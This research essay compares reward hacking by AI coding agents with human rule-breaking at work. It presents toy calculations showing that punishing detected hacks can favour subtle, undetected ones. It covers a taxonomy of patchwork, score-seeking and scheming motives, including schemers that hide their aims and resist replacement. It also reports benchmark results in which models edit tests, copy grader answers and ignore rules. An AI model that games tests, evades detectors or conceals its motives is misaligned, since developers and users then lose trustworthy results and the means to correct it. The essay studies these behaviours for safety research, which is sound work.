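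A small calculation shows how quickly reinforcement can spread a shortcut. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real training run.

Suppose a coding agent can either attempt a hard task honestly or hack the tests. Honest work succeeds on one attempt in five, for an average score of 0.2, while hacking averages 0.9. The agent initially hacks on 2% of attempts, so the odds of hacking against honest work are 2 to 98. Each training update multiplies those odds by exp(difference in average score). The difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and exp(0.7) is about 2.01, so the odds roughly double with each update.

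| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that hack | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 58% |

The calculation requires only that the agent sometimes hacks and that hacking earns more reward. It has no term for the agent's intention or for whether the agent knows a rule against hacking. If the agent never hacks, the odds of hacking start at zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero.

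Real training runs sometimes follow this pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that trained models against a deliberately biased grader, for example one that gave extra credit for self-praise, and compared its scores with unbiased ones. Where hacking occurred, it became obvious after a particular training step, when the biased score kept rising while the unbiased score stalled or fell. The onset varied considerably with the kind of bias. In two settings hacking never appeared, possibly because the model seldom or never produced the behavior that the grader would have rewarded.

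Reinforcement can also teach a model a reward hack without any written reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a higher reward to any answer containing the word "absolutely". Models that wrote out their reasoning first exploited this sooner, but models that answered directly also ended up using the word almost as often as possible. Earning the bonus broke no rule, so this reward hack was not a violation.

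A comparison of two related models suggests the same for tasks with tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at a rate of 13.9%. The survey treats this difference as suggestive, because the comparison covers one family of models and the rates depend heavily on the tasks. The comparison also can't show whether reinforcement had produced a habit or a more determined pursuit of the score.

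### Punishing the hacks that get caught

An obvious response is to punish hacking. Suppose the developer adds a detector and gives every hack it catches a score of −1, while every hack that escapes earns the full score of 1. The agent has a crude hack, such as deleting the failing test, which the detector catches 90% of the time. It also has a subtle one, such as code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, which the detector catches 10% of the time. Their average scores are:

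- crude hack: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8
- subtle hack: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

Honest work still averages 0.2. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the crude hack against honest work by exp(−1.0), or about 0.37, and the odds of the subtle hack by exp(0.6), or about 1.82. Suppose that nearly all of the 58% of attempts that hacked after six updates used the crude method:

| Updates with punishment | Honest work | Crude hack | Subtle hack | Attempts the detector catches |
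|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 57% | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 67% | 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | under 0.01% | 91% | 9% |

Over five updates, a developer who watches only the detector sees cheating fall from 51% of attempts to 4%, but the agent is still cheating on about a third of attempts. After ten updates, it cheats on nine attempts in ten, and the detector catches fewer than one in ten.

If the detector catches a hack with probability p, the hack's average reward is 1 − 2p, which exceeds honest work's 0.2 whenever p is below 40%. The developer can improve the detector until it catches every kind of hack at least 40% of the time, or raise the average reward for honest work. If honest work succeeded on 85% of attempts, even the subtle hack would disappear, because it averages only 0.8.

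The calculation leaves out much, including how punishing one hack affects others. In real training, the punishment may weaken similar hacks, which could suppress the subtle one along with the crude one. Or it might teach the agent to avoid detection in general. Which happens depends on what inside the model produces the hacks.

### Three explanations for one training record

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model's decisions as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the model that influence its actions. For example, a pattern might make a robot grab trash whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. Reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns whose actions earn high scores. One can predict which patterns will last by working out how much each pattern's actions cause it to be selected.

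Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a grading model. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests would earn a fairly high reward, but one that also passed the erroneous tests and wrote whatever the grading model scored highly would earn more. When a reward is flawed in this way, training favors some other motivation over the one the developers intended.

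Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could each earn the maximum reward. A kludge is a patchwork of narrow drives, each operating in its own circumstances. Some of these drives may be rote patterns with no goal behind them, such as changing a test's expected answer when the test fails. A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that directly causes selection, such as a high score. A schemer wants something that selection would make possible later, such as long-term power, and earns high scores to keep its influence until then.

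Suppose an agent edits failing tests in 300 of its 1,000 training tasks. All three explanations could fit the same record of edits and scores, but they predict different behavior when circumstances change.

| | A new grader has an unfamiliar loophole | The agent accepts that scores no longer count | Developers credibly offer a high score for an act that would reveal a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | Misses the loophole unless it resembles a familiar one | Keeps editing tests in familiar situations | Depends on which drives the offer triggers |
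| Fitness-seeker that wants a high score | Looks for the loophole and uses it | Stops editing tests, if the score was its only reason | Accepts |
| Schemer | Uses the loophole if that helps it survive training | Acts according to its later goal | Probably declines, to avoid being found out |

The last column is what *Fitness-Seekers*, a companion analysis from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, calls an "honest test". The test works only if the model believes the offer. A model that suspects developers will interrupt and retrain it may decline even if it wants the score.

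Some fitness-seekers would also pass. An "influence-seeker", which is motivated to remain in use after training, would give up a high score now to avoid being replaced. Redwood Research warns that developers who train away every model that visibly seeks reward could end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. The subtle hack in the toy model poses the same problem, except that here the problem concerns motives.

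Mallen and Shlegeris do not think the argument settles which of the three kinds of motive training will produce. A patchwork of narrow drives does poorly in an unfamiliar training task if the model can predict what would score well but has no drive to do it, so varied training should strengthen more general motives. But developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and then one narrow drive for each could be enough. Narrow drives are also faster because they skip reasoning about scores. General motives, however, are simpler to represent, and a very large number of different long-term goals would produce scheming. Models may also finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have scored well, in which case much of their behavior still comes from the text they were first trained on.

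### How well the explanations match the human categories

The patchwork is the closest counterpart to routine violations. A worker who steps around a guard rail every morning is responding to a familiar place and job, and an agent with a narrow drive to edit failing tests would be responding to familiar circumstances in much the same way. Ryan Greenblatt's account of learned heuristics for looking successful is similar to this explanation.

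The match breaks down because a routine violator knows the rule he is breaking, even if he rarely thinks about it, while a rote pattern in a model might operate the same way whether or not a rule forbade it. By the definition of intent used for models here, behavior that doesn't depend on the rule is not a violation. A patchwork could also include honest drives, and even drives toward ambitious goals, so the term covers much more than corner-cutting.

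Fitness-seekers commit optimizing violations in the wide sense, because they break rules for something beyond the task. But a driver who speeds for excitement usually still wants to reach his destination. A pure score-seeker values the task only as a way to score, and would abandon it whenever something else scored higher. Redwood Research adds that a reward-seeking model might overwrite the reward itself if it found a bug that allowed this. Few workers who cut corners would take over the payroll system. The analogy with optimizing violations could therefore make a fitness-seeker seem safer than it is.

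Also, not every hack is fitness-seeking. Redwood Research excludes rote behavior, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, and suspects that models that only do this are less dangerous because they are less ambitious.

Schemers don't fit any kind of violation well. A schemer might follow every rule during training while intending to cause serious harm later, or it might hack only because an honest model would score too low to survive. Sabotage is the closest human category, but damage may be a side effect of the schemer's goal rather than the goal itself.

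Reinforcement could also produce an error. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when hardcoding an answer earns more reward than leaving a faulty test to fail, training might make the model believe that the developers want hardcoded answers, rather than make the model itself want to hardcode them. The model would then be acting on a false belief about its instructions, which is a mistake in Reason's sense.

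### When the model writes out its plan

The main objection to calling reward hacking a habit is that many models openly reason their way to it. An agent that examines a grader, finds a weakness, considers the alternatives and writes "Let's hack" seems to be deliberating, unlike a worker who steps around a guard rail without thinking.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the objection. It measures whether models can predict what a grader will accept, and whether they can identify a way to exploit the gap between the grader and the real task. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed a measurable ability of this kind when questioned directly. This suggests that these hacks depend on some understanding of the grader. It doesn't show that a model uses that understanding each time it hacks, since a person also needs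 to understand a shortcut before it can become a habit.

The best reply is that habit can influence which plans come to mind. Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested this idea in nine experiments with 3,972 people, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist or chewy or that contained seeds. They chose a dinner, listed every dish they had considered, including those they had rejected at once, and then rated each dish on how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation.

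People mostly thought of dishes they generally liked. They rated 66% of these dishes above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% for suitability that night. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Across the experiments, people then used the circumstances to choose among the few options they had thought of. Morris and colleagues call the first stage, in which options come to mind, a "habit of thought". It saves effort, because nobody can evaluate thousands of possible dinners, but it can leave out the best option.

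Something similar could happen in a language model. Reinforcement usually strengthens the reasoning that precedes a successful action as well as the action itself. If hacks have often been rewarded, a failing test might prompt the thought "I could change the test", and the model might then weigh that option carefully. Its written plan would reflect real deliberation, but past rewards would have selected the options it considered. No experiment described here has shown this in a model.

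Some evidence suggests that useless objects can influence a model's choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents moving through simple grids toward a goal. The agents were drawn to keys that opened nothing, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. This resembles a habit because the pull doesn't depend on any benefit. But the association may come from text about games rather than from reward, and in one of the grids, taking the route with the key didn't disadvantage the agent.

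Planning and habit can also combine in the opposite order. A person may deliberately start a sequence of actions and then run through it automatically, as when a driver decides to go home and follows the usual route. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, found evidence that people use both cached values and such action sequences. An agent might likewise decide to "get the tests passing" and then follow a familiar routine of editing the test, rerunning it and reporting success.

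The problem with this reply is that if a written plan counts both as deliberation and as a possible sign of habit, the habit hypothesis could explain almost any log. The hypothesis needs a prediction that could turn out to be false, and devaluation provides one.

### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment would begin with an agent that reliably edits failing tests. The researchers would convince it that the score no longer matters, then give it familiar tasks without further reward or feedback. They would record how often it mentions editing the test in its reasoning and how often it makes the edit.

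| Explanation | Mentions the edit | Makes the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pursuit of the score | Less often | Much less often |
| Habit of thought, followed by deliberation | About as often as before | Much less often |
| Habit of action | As often as before, or not at all if the act has become automatic | About as often as before |

The agent's edits are a more reliable measure than its written reasoning, which can omit what influenced the model. If the agent stops editing tests once it has accepted that a good score is worth nothing, it was pursuing the score, however automatic the behavior looked. If it keeps editing them, its written plan probably did not cause the edits, and the habit explanation gains support. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader come close to testing this.

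The human studies show how such an experiment could go wrong. The agent may not believe that the score is worthless, just as some participants studied by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues still wanted the outcome that the experimenters had tried to devalue. Asking the agent what it believes would help a little, but it would be better to check whether it also stops doing other things that took effort and that it used to do for the score. The agent might also be editing tests for a different reason, such as to look successful to the user. The researchers would have to remove that incentive too before they could call the behavior a habit.

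The researchers could also limit how much the agent writes before it acts, since people's habits appear when they have to respond quickly. If the agent edits tests only when it has little room to reason, it has the habit but normally overrides it by deliberating. A shorter chain of thought might also make the agent forget the new information about the score, so the researchers would need to repeat that information just before it acts.

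Even an edit that survives every check might not come from reinforcement, since the agent could have learned it from its initial training text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that has not had the experience in question, which here would be the same model before its reinforcement training. If both versions keep editing worthless tests at the same rate, the reinforcement training did not create the habit.

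Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish a lasting change in a model from one that exists only in the text it is currently reading and disappears when a new conversation begins. This distinction matters for interpreting an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), in which three models played series of ten word-guessing games. The models could find the hidden solution, and they kept a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. A model that reads in its memory that a trick has just worked has a good reason to repeat it, so the repetition alone doesn't show a trained habit, although the paper calls hacking "addictive". To count as one, the behavior would have to appear in a new conversation without that memory and continue after the trick had stopped being useful.

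## Surveys and interviews with people who break rules at work

Most of what accident researchers know about violations comes from asking the people who commit them. Their answers mostly suggest that the cause is the work itself, rather than laziness or poor supervision, as managers often assume. However, the evidence is weaker than some of the percentages suggest.

### What predicted rule-breaking offshore

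In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson and colleagues describe a study of 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. Four factors largely predicted how much a person broke the rules:

- Expectation: the person expects to have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- Powerfulness: the person feels skilled and experienced enough to do the job without following procedures closely.
- Opportunity: the person notices chances to take a shortcut or do the job better.
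- Poor planning: nobody has prepared the work properly, so the person solves problems as they come up.

Together, the four factors explained about 64% of the variance in violating (Hudson and colleagues give 62% elsewhere in the paper). Variance measures how much people differ. Predicting each worker's violations from the four factors gives a total squared error about 64% smaller than guessing the group average for everyone. Most predictions of behavior explain 20 to 30% of the variance.

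Hudson and colleagues also tested a "supervise and punish" model, which assumes that people break rules unless someone is watching and will punish them. It explained 20%, and the two models together explained 67%. Of those 67 percentage points, only the four factors could account for 47, only supervision and punishment could account for about 5, and either model could account for the other 15. Hudson and colleagues think the models overlap partly because planning and expectation already reflect much of what good supervision achieves.

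Supervision and good intentions may still matter despite these figures. Hudson and colleagues point out that Shell had already largely solved those problems, and a factor that hardly varies cannot explain why people differ. If every worker had an equally strict supervisor, supervision would explain none of the differences between them, even if removing the supervisors would double the number of violations. Personal values were also relevant, since workers who believed strongly in good engineering practice broke fewer rules.

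The expectation factor also needs caution, because it may partly reflect a habit instead of explaining it. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason defines it as a person's estimate of how likely they are to do something, such as violate a rule. Anyone who breaks rules every week has good reason to expect to do so next week. Hudson and colleagues word it as the expectation that rules will have to be bent to get the work done, which is closer to a cause. They advise managers to ask workers what they expect they will have to do, rather than what they intend to do, because nearly everyone intends to comply.

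Powerfulness also differs from competence. Reason reports that drivers who admit to many violations rate themselves as more skilled than other drivers, and that habitual violators overestimate their control over risky situations. They may be experienced and no more prone to error than anyone else, which probably helps sustain their belief in their own skill and control.

### Sheep and wolves

An earlier offshore study from 1995 sorted workers by whether they minded breaking rules and whether they had done so recently. Hudson and colleagues call workers who dislike breaking rules "sheep" and those who have no problem with it "wolves".

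| | Had broken rules recently | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 29.6% | 33.8% |
| Sheep | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The largest group was the wolves who had not recently broken any rules. Hudson and colleagues conclude that a workplace with few violations may still be prone to them, because many people with clean records would have little difficulty breaking a rule if the occasion arose.

In the same data, people's attitudes toward violations revealed little about whether they committed them. About 47% of the wolves had broken rules recently, and so had about 39% of the sheep, even though they disliked violations. The percentages would fit a sample of only 71 people, and in a sample that small the gap could easily be due to chance.

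### When the work gets in the way

The pharmacy interviews give examples of staff expecting to have to bend the rules. Jones and colleagues asked 24 staff, from dispensing assistants to pharmacists, to describe times they had broken a procedure, what led up to it and what else they could have done. The researchers sorted the violations independently, then discussed them until they agreed.

| Kind | Number | Example |
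|---|---|---|
| Routine | 14 | Staff dispense medicine from unsigned prescriptions issued by a local medical practice. |
| Optimizing | 4 | Staff skip the required questions when selling medicines over the counter, to avoid inconveniencing customers and losing their business. |
| Situational | 8 | Staff leave out steps of the accuracy check because there are too few of them for the workload. |
| Exceptional | 5 | Staff supply controlled drugs past their expiry date to a patient in urgent need of end-of-life care. |

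One pharmacist described trying to work while waiting patients interrupted and reached over to pick things up. The pharmacist cut the accuracy check short and gave a patient 500-milligram tablets of metformin, a diabetes drug, instead of 850-milligram ones. The violation did no harm by itself, but it removed the step that would have caught the error. The pharmacist was then able to stop and report the problem, but got help only by closing the shop and calling the area manager, who was supportive. A second pharmacist arrived after two hours.

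The interviews are better evidence of why people break rules than of how often they do it, because participants chose which violations to describe. They are also poor evidence about harm. Jones and colleagues warned participants beforehand that they would tell a line manager about any patient harm the workplace did not already know about, and nobody then described any.

Nurses' answers also suggest that circumstances and confidence matter. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson et al., 2015) describes a survey of nurses at two children's hospitals in the United States. Nurses rated how much they broke protocol at three steps in giving medication: matching the drug to the patient's record, checking the patient's identity and documenting the dose. They rated each step from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("a great deal"), both for routine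 work and for emergencies.

The nurses reported more violations in emergencies. Waterson and colleagues suggest this is because time pressure makes extra steps harder to take. The two hospitals did not differ significantly, but units within them did. Violations were most common in the units for blood disorders, cancer and transplants, where patients often stay for weeks or months. In routine work, these units stood out on only one step, checking the patient's identity. This fits the researchers' suggestion that nurses who know a patient well see less need to check. If so, the nurses would be relying on real knowledge, which would make their confidence more reasonable than that of the drivers who overrate their skill. But the survey asked how far nurses found themselves "having to" break protocol, which may have encouraged them to think of violations as forced on them.

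Written procedures can also fail because people often don't use them. Reason cites a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which only 58% said they had the procedures open in front of them while working, and only 10% used them for maintenance. 56% of operators and 51% of managers used "black books", their informal notes on how to do the job. Some workers said that the job would never get done if they followed the procedures to the letter, and others preferred to rely on their own skill. Some did not know that the procedure existed, so not following it was an error rather than a violation.

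The railway shunters who stood between moving wagons are the best-known example of people whose work seemed to require a violation. Jones and colleagues based their definitions of the four kinds of violation partly on *Not working to rule*, the psychologist Rebecca Lawton's 1998 study of shunters. The study had only 36 participants, so a handful of different answers could have changed the order of the reasons they gave.

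### How a shortcut spreads through a crew

People at the petrochemical plant passed their black books on to new colleagues, and shortcuts can spread the same way. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, surveyed workers on four high-rise housing projects in three Chinese cities and received 345 usable responses from 550 questionnaires. Workers rated statements about their coworkers, including one about sometimes cutting corners to make a task easier, and later rated the same statements about themselves.

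Workers who reported more violations by their coworkers also reported more of their own. The link was stronger for routine violations (a coefficient of 0.63) than for situational ones (0.51). A coefficient of 0.63 means that if one worker rates coworkers' violations one standard deviation higher than another does, the model predicts 0.63 standard deviations more violations by that worker, with the other factors held equal. Liang and colleagues suggest that routine violations are easier to copy because they are more common on site and experienced workers often commit them.

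After adjustment for other factors, a worker's motivation to be safe predicted situational violations but not routine ones. We would expect this if routine violations are habits, since a person can care about safety and still take the usual shortcut. *Rule Breaking in Organizations* describes research consistent with this explanation, in which people with more varied work were less likely to break rules for their own benefit, apparently because variety made them stop and think.

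The difference may also be partly due to the questions. One item for situational violations was whether workers always used safety equipment, "even when it's not easily available". Someone who agrees with that is almost saying they are motivated to be safe, so the measures of situational violations and safety motivation were bound to be related. The item for routine violations, about cutting corners, has less of this problem.

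The survey also doesn't prove that workers copy each other. Each worker described both their own behavior and their coworkers', and someone who cuts corners may assume that everyone does. A tight schedule could also lead a whole crew to take the same shortcut without any imitation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at a single point in time cannot establish causation.

The pharmacy interviews contain more direct accounts of imitation. One dispenser told Jones and colleagues that seeing a coworker go against a procedure made it seem acceptable. A pharmacist who worked temporarily in different shops said there was no time to read a whole folder of procedures, so asked the dispensers how they did things. A newcomer like this could pick up a shortcut without learning the rule against it. That would be an error, whereas established staff who took the same shortcut knowing the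 rule would be committing a violation.

### Whether violations lead to accidents

The strongest early evidence that violations are more dangerous than errors came from a survey of drivers (1,656 of them, according to Hudson and colleagues). *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (Parker, Reason and colleagues, 1995) used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks people how often they commit various violations, errors and lapses on the road. Drivers who reported more violations were more likely to have had accidents, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. Errors, such as misjudging another car's speed, and lapses, such as trying to pull away in third gear, did not predict accidents.

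Later research has not supported such a sharp contrast. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) combined the results of dozens of studies and found that self-reported accidents had a correlation of 0.13 with violations, among 57,480 drivers, and 0.09 with errors, among 66,028. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variance in self-reported accidents.

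Part of the reason is that accidents are rare. A reckless driver can easily go three years without a crash, and a careful one can be unlucky. de Winter and colleagues simulated five million drivers and found that even a perfect measure of each driver's risk could not correlate with accidents more strongly than

r_max = √(m / (m + k))

Here m is the average number of accidents per driver, and k depends on how unevenly risk is spread among drivers (1 in the simulation). Official records typically contain about 0.16 accidents per driver over three years, which limits the correlation to 0.37. Self-reports typically contain about 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.58. Violations may therefore be more strongly linked to risk than their weak correlation with accidents suggests.

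The correlation may also be partly an artifact of self-reporting. Candid drivers will admit to more speeding and more crashes than guarded drivers, which alone would make the two appear related. This is called common method bias. *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* reports that, in four samples of private and professional drivers, the questionnaire predicted self-reported accidents but not recorded ones. In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) reanalysed the earlier studies along with many unpublished results and concluded that the true correlation between violations and accidents is probably below 0.07.

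The questionnaire does seem to reflect how people actually drive. De Winter and colleagues found that self-reported violations had a correlation of 0.24 with recorded vehicle speed, while errors had no correlation in the expected direction. The distinction between violations and errors is therefore better supported than the claim that only violations lead to crashes.

### Employees who break security rules

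Information-security researchers have arrived at almost the same three categories as accident researchers. In *Routine, Situational, and Exceptional Security Violations in Organizations*, Posey, McCoard and colleagues (2024) distinguish mistakes, deliberate but non-malicious non-compliance, and malicious abuse of computers. They say the second makes up most of what employees do to weaken security. When they applied the categories of routine, situational and exceptional violations to it, employees fell into three groups according to how they perceived the violations, which suggests that colleagues can see the same breach quite differently.

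*The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress* (Posey and Shoss, 2022) surveyed more than 330 remote workers and tracked their stress and compliance for two weeks. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stressed employees can increase cyberattack vulnerability* reports that workers failed to comply in about one task in 20. In 85% of the cases where they knowingly broke a rule, they said they did it to do their work better, get information they needed or help someone else. Cyber Florida's *UCF study shows 2/3 of employees neglect cyber policies* adds that two-thirds of the participants broke a rule at least once in ten workdays, and that only 3% of incidents involved malicious intent.

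An employee stealing data is unlikely to admit it in a survey, so 3% is probably too low. The figure also can't tell us how often AI agents that break rules intend harm. Most employees have ordinary reasons not to damage the company that pays them, and training may not give a model similar reasons.

### What people's own accounts cannot show

Common method bias could affect the offshore and construction studies as much as the driver surveys, since workers in both studies reported their own violations and the supposed causes. It might have inflated the 64% figure, though nobody can tell from these data by how much. The four factors also come from one company with good procedures and well-intentioned staff. A study of a badly run platform might produce a different list, with supervision near the top.

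Self-reports are likely to miss the most habitual violations, because people can't report a shortcut they no longer notice. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacy staff who follow local custom may break rules unknowingly. Observing people at work helps, although they may behave better when a researcher is watching. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* used both observation and interviews with 23 senior anaesthetists, and it also found that violations depended on the rule and the situation as well as the person.

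The explanations people give after breaking a rule are partly justifications. It is more comfortable to say that the job required a shortcut than to admit that one couldn't be bothered, so researchers who classify violations from interviews, using only the rule breaker's account, could record routine violations as situational. Observers may judge violations less generously. *Rule Breaking in Organizations* cites a study in which employees who broke rules for what they saw as the good of the organization received lower performance ratings from both supervisors and coworkers.

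### Predictions for AI models

If reward hacking resembles workers' violations, models should hack more when an obstacle blocks the honest route to finishing a task. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task with and without the obstacle. More hacking with the obstacle would not be enough to establish the resemblance, because a model that optimizes only for its score would also hack more when hacking was the only way to get one. Researchers could then let the model honestly stop without finishing, for the same score as the hack. A model that optimizes only for its score would gain nothing by hacking, but one that optimizes for finishing the task might still hack.

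Hacking should also rise when opportunities are easier to see, for instance when the model can edit the test files in its working folder. Almost every explanation of reward hacking predicts this, including sabotage, so a positive result would be weak evidence about motive. It would be more useful for interpreting good behavior. A model that has never cheated in tests with no visible shortcut could be like the offshore workers classed as wolves who had not yet broken any rules.

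Confidence is a better test because two theories lead to different predictions about it. Workers who felt skilled enough to manage without procedures broke more rules, so a confident model should skip more of the checks it has been told to make. But according to the calculation of how reinforcement spreads a hack, a more capable model should hack less, because it gains less from cheating if it usually succeeds honestly. Researchers would need to measure confidence separately from ability, perhaps by comparing runs in which a model is equally likely to succeed but expresses different degrees of certainty. They should also count skipped checks separately from faked results, since a model that is sure its code is right has a reason to skip a test but not to fake one.

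Planning and imitation also lead to predictions. A model that receives the information and tools it needs before starting should hack less than one that discovers halfway through that something is missing. A model that reads a log of another agent taking a shortcut should be more likely to take it too, especially if the log presents the shortcut as normal practice.

Finally, a model's stated good intentions should predict little about whether it hacks. But this could be true merely because nearly every model says it will follow the rules. The answers then couldn't distinguish the models that will from those that won't, just as good intentions could not distinguish the offshore workers who broke rules from those who didn't. A fairer test would ask the model before each task both whether it intends to follow the rules and whether it expects to be able to finish without breaking them. If models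 resemble the offshore workers, the second answer should predict hacking much better than the first.

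## Tests that give models a chance to cheat

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a task and see whether a model takes it, so they don't have to rely on the model's self-reports.

The best-known early result comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The testers asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a program that fine-tunes language models (trains them further on new examples), and tried adding various requests to the instructions. They ran each version 20 times and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

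| Request added to the instructions | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The difference between 70% and 95% is only 14 versus 19 runs out of 20, which could be chance. The table is therefore poor evidence that any wording helped or hurt, though it does show that no wording stopped most of the hacking.

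Ignorance of the user's wishes probably doesn't explain this. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", and those hacks may have been mistakes in Reason's sense. The table doesn't show whether the hacking came from habit or calculation, because either would lead a model to ignore a polite request.

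Another behavior in the same tests looks more like habit. In a task about programming contests, agents often wrote code to read the contest answers, although the task contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents might have learned it from hacks in training. If so, they were repeating a trick that could not work here. They also made an error, because they had a false belief about the files.

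The high rates occurred only on certain tasks. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR suggests that RE-Bench made hacking easier, and perhaps gave the model the idea, by showing it the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder than those in HCAST.

Newer models respond to warnings unevenly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to predict results from tables of data. In one task the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each source's average instead of learning the underlying pattern. A hidden test with new sources exposed this shortcut. Across all tasks, agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. A rule against such shortcuts lowered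 the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but four models did not change significantly and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51% to 59%.

In the runs without that rule, the agents' only stated goal was to get the best score, and averaging by group is an ordinary technique, so many of those runs may have broken no rule. The runs with the rule are better evidence of violations.

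For six of the seven agents, another AI judge found signs in at least 88% of the hacking runs that the agent had recognized the shortcut. But an agent can recognize a shortcut without seeing that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its hacking runs and submitted the result anyway. Submitting a result despite such doubts is much closer to a knowing violation.

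### When no honest solution exists

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models on impossible coding tasks, which included short programming puzzles and repairs to real projects with many files. The software running the agents returned each failed attempt and allowed up to ten, which pressured them to keep trying despite the instruction to stop. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the repairs where a false test appeared alongside the correct one. When one test instead had a wrong answer, it cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the puzzles.

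The effect of the instructions' wording varied by task. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time when told to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, with or without an added instruction to pass them all. When the instructions explained what to do about a flawed test, it cheated 1% of the time, and o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Much of the cheating under the looser instructions therefore looks like a mistake about which requirement took priority. On the repairs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

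The researchers reduced cheating more effectively by letting agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run at once. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. We would expect this drop if the violations were situational. A fixed habit of gaming failing tests should have persisted, and an agent that wanted only to pass the tests had nothing to gain by flagging the task. Such an agent might, however, have guessed that its real grader would reward the flag.

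Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to the exit, and stricter wording lowered its cheating rate on the repairs only from 55% to 50%. On the tasks with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating consisted of editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used a wide range of tricks. Such rigid behavior is closer to a routine violation. But the study counts any forbidden edit as cheating, even one that corrects a faulty test, and some of these agents may have been fixing the test because they thought that was sensible.

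### When honest work is possible but harder

Impossible tasks can't show whether a model would cheat when it doesn't need to. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models work that they could do honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. o3 instead listed the folder's contents, found an index belonging to the grader, and copied the answers in two steps.

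Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, while o3 hacked at a rate of 11.8%. The study then made the honest work harder, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
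| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much individually, but a rise in every model is hard to dismiss. This pattern fits Reason's path of least effort and the toy calculation in which a hack becomes more common when honest work succeeds less often. It doesn't fit a habit in the psychologists' sense, because a response triggered only by a familiar situation shouldn't depend on how much work the alternative takes.

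Hacking also jumped when agents had to complete five linked steps rather than four. The fifth step was the first they could not check themselves, because the grader used data they couldn't see. The offshore workers similarly broke rules when they hadn't been given what they needed to do the job properly, but a score-seeker would also start cheating when it became unsure of passing.

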